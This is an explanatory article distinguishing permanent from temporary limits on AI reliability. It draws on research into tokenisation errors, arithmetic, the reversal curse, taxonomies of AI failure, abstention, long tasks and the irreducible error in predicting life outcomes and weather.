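# Permanent and Temporary Limits on the Reliability of AI

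## What makes a limit permanent

Many mistakes by artificial intelligence (AI) systems occur because the systems are not yet good enough, and these often disappear as the systems improve. Others would remain however good the systems became, because the information needed to settle the question does not exist, no computation can reach the answer, or nobody has defined what a right answer would be. A *current limit* is a failure that a better model, more computation, more data or added tools could remove. A *permanent limit* is a ceiling on reliability that remains for any system while the task and the available information stay the same. The two can be hard to tell apart because either can lead to a wrong answer.

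### Capability and reliability

*Capability* is whether a system can do a task at least some of the time. *Reliability* is how often it does the task correctly across repeated attempts or many instances. Suppose a bank has software that reads the handwritten amounts on cheques and gets 95% of them right. The software has the capability, but if the bank can tolerate only one misread cheque in 10,000, it is not reliable enough, because it will misread about 500. At 99% accuracy, it would still misread about 100. To be 95% confident that a better program's error rate was below one in 10,000, the bank would have to check about 30,000 cheques and find no mistakes.

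Researchers sometimes report both the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. If a system succeeds 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.05⁵, or more than 99.9999%. Its chance of succeeding on all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

### Language models and agents

Most of the debate about AI's reliability concerns *language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a language model to predict text. It reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answers one token at a time. *Tools* are programs that a model can use, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results.

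Tokens explain some otherwise baffling failures. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the word has only one. Such a model may receive the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight separate letters. These are *correlated errors*, which recur on the same step each time someone repeats the attempt, so repetition does not remove them. The same model gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, but there the disagreement would warn a user not to trust the answers.

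A few more terms describe how agents fail on tasks with many steps. The *per-step error rate* is the chance that the agent does a single step wrongly. Whether such errors must add up to failure on a long task is disputed. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether an answer or step is correct.

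In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much capability and reliability can differ in AI agents. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two collections: GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so on every run. The researchers measured consistency with the score (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task. An agent that succeeds on all five scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five. Their notion of reliability is therefore broader than a success rate, and it also covers how well an agent handles a reworded instruction and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Over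 two years of new models, reliability in this broader sense improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. The newest models in the sample, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, so the scores are dated.

How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it works unattended. For comparison, the American aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

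### What is held fixed?

People who call something "impossible for AI" always leave unstated what they are holding fixed. They may mean that it is impossible for a particular model, for a kind of model working without tools, for any computer, or for any predictor that has only the given information. Only the last two are permanent limits.

DeepSeek-V3's trouble counting the letter D is a limit of that one model. DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It spells the word letter by letter and counts the Ds correctly.

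Limits on a kind of model can look far more final, because some of them have been proved. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, which was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it must finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It reads only "out of" in both cases, so it cannot tell the sentences apart and will be wrong at least half the time, however much data or computation it has. This limit is proved but still temporary, because a model that reads the whole sentence does not have it.

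For a limit on any computer, Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without its key. If the cipher is sound, a vastly more intelligent system faces the same hopeless search as a poor one. (Claims of this sort have to state the machine and the time allowed. The researchers write of classical computers, and a large quantum computer could break some ciphers now in use.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the same research, uses pet photographs as an example of missing information. A program given millions of labelled photographs can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it cannot learn to tell a pet's birthday, because a photograph does not show it.

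The limit would disappear if someone told the program the date. Changing the task or adding information can therefore remove a permanent limit, but improving the system cannot. Tools are a slightly awkward case because some of them add information. A calculator only computes what the question already determines, while a search engine or a camera can supply a missing fact. If that fact is on a public web page, the failure is a current limit, since a search would remove it. The limit is permanent only if nobody can supply the fact by the time the answer is due.

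### A coin, a product and a theorem

If someone calling a fair coin before the toss says "heads" with probability h, and the coin lands heads half the time whatever they say, their chance of being right is h/2 + (1 − h)/2, which equals one half for any h. A more intelligent caller would therefore be right no more often. Statisticians call this *irreducible error*, the error that even the best possible predictor would make, given the information it has.

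The 50% limit on predicting a coin flip applies to a caller who must call before the flip and has not seen the coin. More information raises the limit. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips, in which the coin landed on the side that had faced up at the start about 51% of the time. A caller who sees which side starts facing up therefore has a slight advantage. A caller who may call while the coin is in the air, using a fast camera and a good model of its motion, could have a large one.

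Neither missing information nor the limits of computation can stop a model from multiplying two 20-digit numbers without a calculator. The two numbers fully determine the answer, and the schoolbook method finds it in 400 single-digit multiplications plus some addition. Yet language models were bad at this for years, and the failures seemed hard to fix. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) to multiply two four-digit numbers. With standard training it got under 1% right, and so did a much larger network. The middle digits of a product depend on many pairs of digits at once, and training settled into a state that ignored most of those pairs. They then trained the small network on examples that included the intermediate steps, and deleted a few of those steps at each stage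 until only the question and the answer remained. That network got 100% right, which shows that the obstacle had been the training method.

The amount of written working also affects accuracy. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives GPT-5's accuracy on multiplication, judged on the first 15 significant digits, as 14.2% with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with the maximum.

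By the end of October 2026, several models could largely do the task. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested a range of models on 20 products of 20-digit numbers each, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got all 20 right by written reasoning. Other models got between none and seven right. Many of their failures came from running out of the permitted 32,768 tokens, so the fixed token budget was part of what limited them. A perfect score on 20 problems is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, however, because a system that errs 14% of the time would still get all 20 right about once in 20 tries.

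Mohsenvand's own system goes further, although it started from one of the models that scored zero. It sets the sum out on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time. From those cells alone, the model produces a digit, a carry and the next operation, and an ordinary program writes them down and moves the view. Because each step depends only on the cells in view, there are just 2,446 different situations to check, and the model handles every one correctly. A formal proof extends this to numbers of any length. The guarantee doesn't cover the program that moves the view, but that program chooses none of the digits. This limit was therefore temporary, and the error rate for the model's part of the work is now zero.

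Giving a model a calculator is the more obvious remedy, though an imperfect one. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it could run code, did far better than other models at adding long numbers. It still made errors when it failed to use the tool or copied the tool's answer wrongly.

Opinion has had the least time to catch up in the case of hard theorems. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that a staff member had given Claude the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, to work on. Claude did not succeed, but it improved a known result on a related problem. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written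 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community confirmed it within about a day using several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The hypothesis was the same in August as in November. The difference came from more work (Alpöge spoke of over 250,000 pages), his collaboration with Claude, and perhaps a stronger version of the model. Every theorem has a proof by definition, so a program that listed all possible proofs in order of length and checked each one would eventually find a proof, though this could take longer than anyone can wait. And before someone finds a proof, nobody may know that the statement is a theorem. Until November, nobody had ruled out that the Riemann hypothesis was unprovable from the usual axioms, in which case every attempt to prove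 it from them would have failed. Repeated failures therefore don't show whether a limit is permanent or temporary.

### High ceilings, and declining to answer

A permanent limit is not necessarily low, and its existence doesn't show whether machines do better or worse than people. In a simple guessing game, a player names each card in a shuffled 52-card deck before it is turned face up. A player who remembers nothing will get one right on average. A player who remembers every card that has gone, and always names one that is left, has a 1/52 chance on the first card, 1/51 on the second and so on up to certainty on the last, which gives an average of about 4.5 correct guesses. No predictor can average more without extra information, so this limit is permanent. A machine with a perfect memory reaches it easily, averaging several times as many correct guesses as a person who forgets the cards.

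A limit on how many questions a system can answer correctly also does not force it to give wrong answers, because it can abstain, meaning decline to answer or say that it does not know. Chow proposed in 1970 that classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, should abstain when uncertain, and *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) applied the idea to language models. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme version, a system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be limited, but it need never state a falsehood. An argument that a system cannot always answer therefore does not establish that it must sometimes be wrong.

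Figures from OpenAI show how much the difference can matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model is slightly ahead on the usual measure, the share of right answers. But when the newer model answers, it is right about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one.

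Declining to answer works well only if the system knows when to do it. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that do not exist, found that Gemma 3 invented answers 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 7.3% of the time. The models that declined most often on these questions also tended to decline more often on questions about real things, so some of their caution was a general reluctance to answer. Rabanser and colleagues found a related weakness in agents. On GAIA, newer models were not noticeably better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

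In some tasks, a system cannot decline to act. A self-driving car that cannot tell whether the shape ahead is a child or a shadow must either brake or keep going, and doing nothing means keeping going. When a system must act and the available information does not determine which action is right, the limit on how often it can be right also sets a minimum on how often it will be wrong.

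## How researchers have classified AI's limits

Researchers have published many lists of what AI cannot do, but few separate permanent limits from current ones. Some authors sort tasks by whether a right answer exists and whether any data could reveal it. Others sort the weaknesses they see in the systems of their time. Both groups often use words like "impossible" and "fundamental" for limits that a better system would remove, so how an author sorted the limits matters more than the label.

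### Lists that sort tasks

In 2019 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gave a talk called *How to recognize AI snake oil*, about products sold as AI that he thought could not work. One was marketed as able to judge a job applicant's personality from a 30-second video, based on body language and speech patterns and not on what the applicant said. TIME reports that people downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times.

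Narayanan divided applications of AI into three groups. The first is perception, which includes recognising faces, identifying songs and turning speech into text. These tasks have definite right answers, so a system can keep improving with enough data and computing power. The second is automated judgment, which includes filtering spam, grading essays and detecting hate speech. Narayanan expected AI to get better at these tasks but never to be perfect, because reasonable people disagree about the correct decision. The third is the prediction of social outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a new employee will do well. He called these applications "fundamentally dubious" because nobody can predict the future. Part of his evidence was COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. It used 137 pieces of information about each person and was right about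 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and the number of prior offences was right about 67%.

Narayanan's groups match the causes of permanent limits fairly well. In automated judgment, nobody has settled what counts as success, and in social prediction, information is missing. Perception fits less well, because a blurred photograph may not contain enough detail for any system to identify someone reliably. "Nobody can predict the future" is also too broad, because astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor gave better reasons why social outcomes are hard to predict in *A sneak peek into the book*, a preview on their AI Snake Oil blog. A layoff or a lottery win can change someone's life without warning, and a single emergency room visit can lead to medical bills that affect a family for years. Often nobody can collect the data that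 would help.

The preview also describes two obstacles to automating content moderation, the job of deciding which posts a social network should remove. First, AI handles context badly. A man took a photograph for his toddler's doctor, and Google's software mistook it for child abuse and reported him to the police. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that better systems might fix this. The deeper obstacle, they argue, is that people have to decide which posts are acceptable, and AI can only apply the rules they set. Software could also set rules, but no test could show that it had chosen the right ones.

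In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor describe generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, as making remarkable progress but still immature and unreliable. They are much harsher about predictive AI, which forecasts what people will do. Seb Murray, reporting for MIT Sloan on a talk about the book, highlights another distinction, between tools used in hiring, lending and criminal justice that don't work and those that work as claimed but do harm because of how people use them.

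In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) classified AI failures using reported incidents. From a database of over 800 AI controversies, they kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them repeatedly until they had a stable set of causes. They identified ten types of failure in four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and failures of communication such as false advertising. Only two of the ten types are impossible tasks, which they think no AI system could ever do.

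A task is *conceptually impossible* if nothing observable is plausibly related to what the system is supposed to predict. Raji and colleagues' main example is software for inferring "criminality" from a face, which researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020. If police arrest people of some appearances more than others, such software might match arrest records better than chance, but it would be predicting arrests rather than criminality. A task is *practically impossible* if the relation exists but nobody has the data to learn it. Predictive policing, for example, needs accurate records of when and where crimes happen. Many crimes go unreported, and the records depend on where police look, so Raji and colleagues conclude that such data do not exist and never will.

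Some practical impossibilities are temporary, however. Raji and colleagues note that a task may be practically impossible for one set of developers and feasible for another. They partly blame the failure of IBM's attempts to support cancer diagnosis and treatment on American medical records, which are often fragmented and miscoded. A country with better records would not face the same obstacle. Conversely, one of their engineering failures involves a limit that looks permanent. Nest Labs recalled a smoke alarm in 2014 because a feature that let owners switch it off with a wave of the hand could be triggered by accident. Raji and colleagues say no sensor can recognise a wave with complete accuracy, but they count the alarm as an engineering failure because it lacked a safeguard to keep a misread wave from silencing it.

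The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reprinted Raji and colleagues' table of failure types in a section on risks from malfunctions, but changed the meaning of impossible tasks. Raji and colleagues considered a task impossible only if nothing built for it could ever work. The report describes impossible tasks as attempts to do something beyond the capability of a general-purpose AI system. This definition covers current limits as well as permanent ones, since a later system may have the capability.

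### Lists that sort the weaknesses of systems

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, examined what kept the AI systems of the time from automating most intellectual work. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues drew on published research and expert interviews for *Understanding AI Trajectories*, which lists four shortcomings: poor performance on certain types of task, insufficient reliability, insufficient adaptability and little capacity for original insight. The institute's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, describes the difficult types of task as those whose results are hard to check, those that take people a long time, and those in messy, realistic surroundings. An example of the last is a vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run, which failed to make a profit.

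Heitmann and colleagues attribute much of the progress on these shortcomings to scaling, meaning more computing power for training and running models. They expect scaling to continue but are unsure how much of the remaining progress will need new ideas. Adaptability seems the shortcoming that scaling alone is least likely to fix. Some of the experts thought that a system would have to keep learning after its release, as a new employee learns on the job, and UK AISI doubts that current systems have a natural mechanism for this. Most of the people the institute interviewed thought that scaling would be enough, so the list may lean towards limits that scaling can remove. The list also leaves out most permanent limits by design, because it compares systems with skilled people and so omits tasks that neither can do.

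In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) describe five limits of large language models (LLMs) that they argue scaling cannot fix. These are hallucination (fluent falsehoods), poor use of long inputs, weak reasoning, errors in using retrieved documents, and a poor fit between text and images in models that handle both. They trace all five to three causes: no program can compute the answers to some questions, training data contain too few examples of rare facts, and a finite model can store only so much. Some of their theorems on hallucination apply to any computer program, but many of their other arguments concern how developers currently build and train language models.

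Their argument about long inputs shows how much that difference can matter. A transformer gives every token in view a score and divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens according to those scores. Mohsin and colleagues prove that if one token matters and the rest are distractors, the share of attention on the relevant token shrinks towards zero as the input grows, unless its score grows too. The score has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If every distractor scores zero, the relevant token needs a score of about 6.9 to keep half the attention among 1,000 tokens and about 13.8 among a million, so the score only has to double for an input a thousand times longer. The proof shows that a model with a fixed score would fail, but not that training can't raise the score. Mohsin and colleagues still call poor use of long inputs a mathematical necessity, although their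 own table of remedies includes training on longer texts.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses "fundamental" more loosely. In this survey, fundamental failures are usually intrinsic to the design of language models and affect many kinds of task. The survey separates these from weaknesses in particular domains and from problems of robustness, where a model seems to manage a task but fails when the wording changes. Reasoning about what other people believe is one of the domain weaknesses. GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests of it, while the later o1-mini could solve many of them, but small changes to the tests could easily make it fail. The survey classes cognitive biases as fundamental, although one cause it names is biased training text, which developers can change.

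A 2026 course by Shocklab, a research group at the University of Cape Town, sorts failures by durability, as patched, reduced or structural. This scheme is easy to apply because anyone can see whether a failure has gone away, but one that has lasted for years may still be temporary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is a report on how AI might develop after it matches human abilities. It lists hard limits that physics, logic and the difficulty of computation impose on any machine, but warns that these may lie well beyond the practical limits of real systems.

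### Mathematics, 2023 to 2026

*Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder et al., 2023) tested two January 2023 versions of ChatGPT, along with GPT-4, partly on new problem sets that working mathematicians had assembled. ChatGPT was most useful for looking up facts. GPT-4 could handle undergraduate mathematics but failed at graduate level, where Frieder and colleagues judged an average classmate a better source of exam answers.

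These were measurements of particular models, but such failures could easily be taken as signs of a deeper limit. Two years later, Mohsin and colleagues compared language models to players of Mad Libs, a game of filling in missing words, because the models relied on statistical association instead of manipulating facts logically. They concluded that scaling alone could not fix failures of reasoning.

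In October 2025, UK AISI judged that AI matched human experts in some areas where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding. But most of the experts it interviewed still saw the lack of original, scientifically valuable insight as a major shortcoming. In November 2026, less than four years after the first ChatGPT version that Frieder and colleagues tested, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems also settled other long-open problems that autumn.

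Mohsin and colleagues were partly right. Their claim was about scale alone, and they recommended methods that verify each step of an argument, as a proof checker does. But readers who took "fundamental" to mean "permanent" would have been badly misled. UK AISI gave a more useful explanation of why some fields moved first. Where answers are easy to check, developers can reward a model for correct ones and so improve it further. Narayanan did not include mathematics in his three groups, but his rule for perception supports this explanation, because a proof is either valid or invalid.

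### The reversal curse

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that language models often could not recall a fact in the reverse of the order they had learned it, and called this the reversal curse. Santana (2026), in *The Reversal Curse*, recounts their two experiments. In the first, they trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. The models could supply the description when given the name, but did little better than guess at the name when given the description. In the second, they asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not reliably name her son. Overall, it named a celebrity's parent correctly about 79% of the time, but named the child correctly only 33% of the time when given the parent.

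The main explanation is that a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A sentence that gives Tom Cruise's name and then his mother's trains the model to produce her name after his, but not his after hers. Earlier researchers took this to be an inherent limit of models that write from left to right. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model trained only on facts in one direction, the correct answer to a reversed question scores no higher than the wrong ones. The paper then gets round the problem by changing the training data, which raised the share of correct answers from almost none to 40% in a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Like the proof about the trigram model, the theorem is correct but stops applying when the set-up changes.

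*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments that separated two possible causes of reversal failures, word order and a failure to grasp that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of". Word order seems to be the cause, and training on both orders largely removed the problem.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked at what a remedy does inside a model. They showed models most facts in both directions, to teach them that the relation was reversible, but gave a few facts in one direction only. After ordinary training, accuracy on the missing reversals was near 0%. They then hid parts of the training sentences and trained the models to restore them, so that the models sometimes had to predict the first name from the second. On fictional celebrities, accuracy rose to 45% for a small version of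 Gemma 3, and to 86% for BERT, an older model that reads in both directions. When the researchers never hid the first name, accuracy was zero. The improved models seemed to store each fact twice, once per direction, and the researchers found no simple link between the two entries. (They could not rule out a complicated one.)

Those were small models with deliberately one-sided training. The newest test of leading models, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, February 2026), covered 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with questions about each fact in both directions. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions correctly and 74% of the reversed ones. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so models could recognise answers they had failed to produce. Letting the models reason before answering also narrowed the gap. The study counted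 a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the passage leading up to it. By that test GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, so most of their errors came from failing to retrieve facts they had stored.

The gap in accuracy between questions that ask for a fact in one order and questions that reverse it was 46 points for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 9 for GPT-5, but the questions were different, so the figures do not measure progress. Published text rarely mentions a celebrity's mother except as the celebrity's mother, whereas many Wikipedia facts probably appear elsewhere in either order. Training on text that gives a fact in both orders would shrink the gap without changing how a model learns. The reversal curse is best described as a current limit that has become smaller in practice, though its cause remains under ordinary training. Song and colleagues still classed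 it as fundamental in 2026, which is defensible if the word refers to that method of training.

### Long tasks

The lists disagree most about long tasks. In 2025 UK AISI thought people still had the advantage on tasks of more than a few hours, but that this could change soon. It cited METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which had estimated that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. On that trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2030. METR has since reported a faster pace. But the institute listed reliability as a separate shortcoming, and warned that small errors can compound over many steps.

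Mohsin and colleagues argue that errors become more likely as a model's output gets longer. During training, a model predicts the next token of existing text, mostly written by people. In use, it continues its own text, so an early mistake leaves it working from text unlike anything it trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. They add that the model has no mechanism for detecting or correcting this drift. This is a reasonable description of a model that has only learned to predict existing text, but it is less accurate for one that developers have also trained by reinforcement learning. Such a model writes its own answers during training and is rewarded for good ones, so it practises on text that contains its own mistakes. Mohsin and colleagues themselves describe methods in which a model drafts an answer, checks it and revises it.

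Neither Narayanan nor Raji and colleagues have a category for task length. By Narayanan's rule, AI should keep improving at a long task with a definite right answer, while a task that takes a computer a fraction of a second, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, can be hopeless if the information is missing. Song and colleagues are closer to Mohsin and colleagues because they count difficulty combining several reasoning steps as a fundamental failure. Part of the disagreement is about what to call the problem. If long tasks go wrong only because each step might introduce an error, a lower error rate per step or a better way of catching mistakes would help, and length would not be a separate limit.

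### Which lists have aged well

Lists of AI's observed failures have gone out of date quickly. GPT-4's trouble with graduate mathematics was no longer current within a few years, and the complaint about original insight was outdated within about a year. Heitmann and colleagues allowed for this by including eight indicators that readers could use to tell when their snapshot no longer held.

Explanations of AI's limits have better predicted which limits would last only when the cause lay in the task. Researchers who blamed the reversal curse on left-to-right prediction, or weak mathematics on learning from text, were partly right about the models they studied. But those causes lay inside the system, where developers could work on them, and they did. By contrast, better models have not made it possible to identify criminality from a face, and they cannot recover crimes that nobody recorded.

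Still, lists of this kind have faced an easier test, because "conceptually impossible" is partly a matter of definition and no new system is likely to refute it. And the fact that a task had a definite right answer did not guarantee that AI products would do well at it. In 2019 Narayanan put diagnosis from medical scans among the tasks on which AI had already matched or beaten people. About three years later he and Kapoor wrote that AI for healthcare had been "failure after failure", and mocked a 2016 prediction by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. A scan may have a correct reading, but developers need enough good data to train a system to find it, and radiologists do more than read scans.

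A list of limits can also last because it claims very little. The hard limits in *From AGI to ASI* will presumably hold for as long as there are computers, but they don't help a court decide whether to buy a risk-scoring tool. Narayanan made a riskier claim, that AI is not substantially better at predicting social outcomes than manual scoring with a few features. He called it falsifiable and said he would change his mind if contrary evidence came to light.

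## Outcomes that the available information does not determine

Whether Narayanan's claim about social outcomes lasts depends on how much of the prediction error a better system could remove. The remaining error is irreducible, and it is simple to calculate for a yes-or-no event.

### The best possible forecast

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything the predictor knows. If the predictor must answer yes or no, it does best by always answering yes, and it will be wrong in 30% of cases. Answering yes only 70% of the time, to match the odds, would raise the error rate to 42%. In general, when the chance is q, the lowest achievable error rate is the smaller of q and 1 − q.

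Forecasts that give a probability need a different score, usually the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is zero when p equals q, but the forecaster cannot reduce the first. When q = 0.7, a perfect forecaster therefore averages 0.21. One who overconfidently says 90% averages 0.25, the same as one who always says 50%.

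The value of q depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose someone discovers a fact that divides the 70% cases into two equal groups. In one group the event always happens, and in the other it happens 40% of the time. The best guesser who knows this fact is wrong in 20% of cases, and the best possible Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.12. A forecaster who did not know the fact and said 70% every time would still seem to be forecasting as well as possible, because 70% of the events happened. Outside games and textbooks, nobody knows q, so researchers cannot calculate the irreducible error from a forecaster's results and have to infer it from how well the best attempts do.

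### Predicting how children's lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports one such attempt, a 2017 contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes. The organisers gave entrants 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six things about the family when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had faced eviction, the main caregiver had lost a job, or the caregiver had taken job training. For half the families, entrants also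 received the answers to train their programs. The organisers held back the rest for scoring.

The contest received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The organisers scored entries by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers also built a simple model that used only the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome or a close proxy for it at age nine. This model did slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others.

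Predictions of eviction with an R² of 0.05 are only slightly better than predicting the average rate for every family. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) reports that about 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction. Predicting a 6% chance for every family gives a Brier score of about 0.056, and an R² of 0.05 lowers that to about 0.054. If the prediction must be yes or no, answering "no eviction" every time is right about 94% of the time but never identifies a family that needs help.

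The teams used varied methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best predictions were to the truth, and every team predicted poorly for the same few families. This suggests that the available information limited their accuracy more than their methods did, though having too few families to learn from could also have limited all of them.

Nearly a decade later, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) returned to the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, using up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model that used a single fact was 0.01. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as height at 15, which had an R² of 0.62, but a model that used only the child's sex and relative height at nine did just as well.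 Cantrell and colleagues used established kinds of machine learning and did not try language models or the newest programs for analysing tables of data, so a better method might still predict more. So far, though, the results support Narayanan.

### Later events, missing facts and too few families

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the error came from. They chose many of these families because a child's grades had been much higher or lower than the contest's best program predicted.

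Lundberg and colleagues first split the average squared error of the predictions into two parts. Children whose recorded information is identical will still get different grades. No program can tell these children apart, so the best it can do is predict their average grade for all of them. The spread of grades around that average is the irreducible error. The program may also get the average wrong, which they call *learning error*.

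Some of the irreducible error came from events after age nine, which count as chance relative to the recorded data. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood and parents with steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began failing at school and eventually dropped out. A boy called Charles did well at an online school except in the one term that the survey happened to record, when he worked unsupervised in the basement and played video games. He reported an average grade of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4. The prediction was 3.15.

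Other causes already existed at age nine, but the survey had missed them or recorded them crudely. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activity for a time, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. The survey had no question about neighbours, and Lola's grades were well above the prediction. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative of the four possible answers. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

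The learning error arose because the entrants had too few families to learn from, only 2,121. If each of the 12,942 facts were a yes or no, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert picked out 1,000 facts and a model considered them only singly and in pairs, the model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities.

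The effect of more data therefore depends on the kind of data. Data on more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. More facts about each family would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because the program would have more to learn from the same number of cases. The interviews did not identify a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. They also cannot show how much of the error each cause accounts for, and people who already know an outcome can usually find a reason for it. The contest's scores reflect learning error as well as irreducible error, so the limit on predicting these children's grades could be well above an R² of 0.2.

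### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The physical laws that govern weather are known, but weather is *chaotic*, meaning that small differences in its starting state grow until they change the whole outcome. Forecasters never know the exact temperature, wind and humidity everywhere, so every forecast starts slightly wrong.

Chaos alone does not set a final limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. If errors doubled every five days, halving the starting error would always add five days of useful forecasts. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow fastest and then spread to larger ones, so each improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before. If the first halving added four days, the next two, the next one and so on, the total gain could never exceed eight days, however good the instruments became.

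*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. Later work changed the estimate only a little. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues calculated that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. If errors doubled steadily every five days, a tenfold cut would add more than 16 days, so their result fits Lorenz's argument that each further reduction in starting errors extends forecasts by less.

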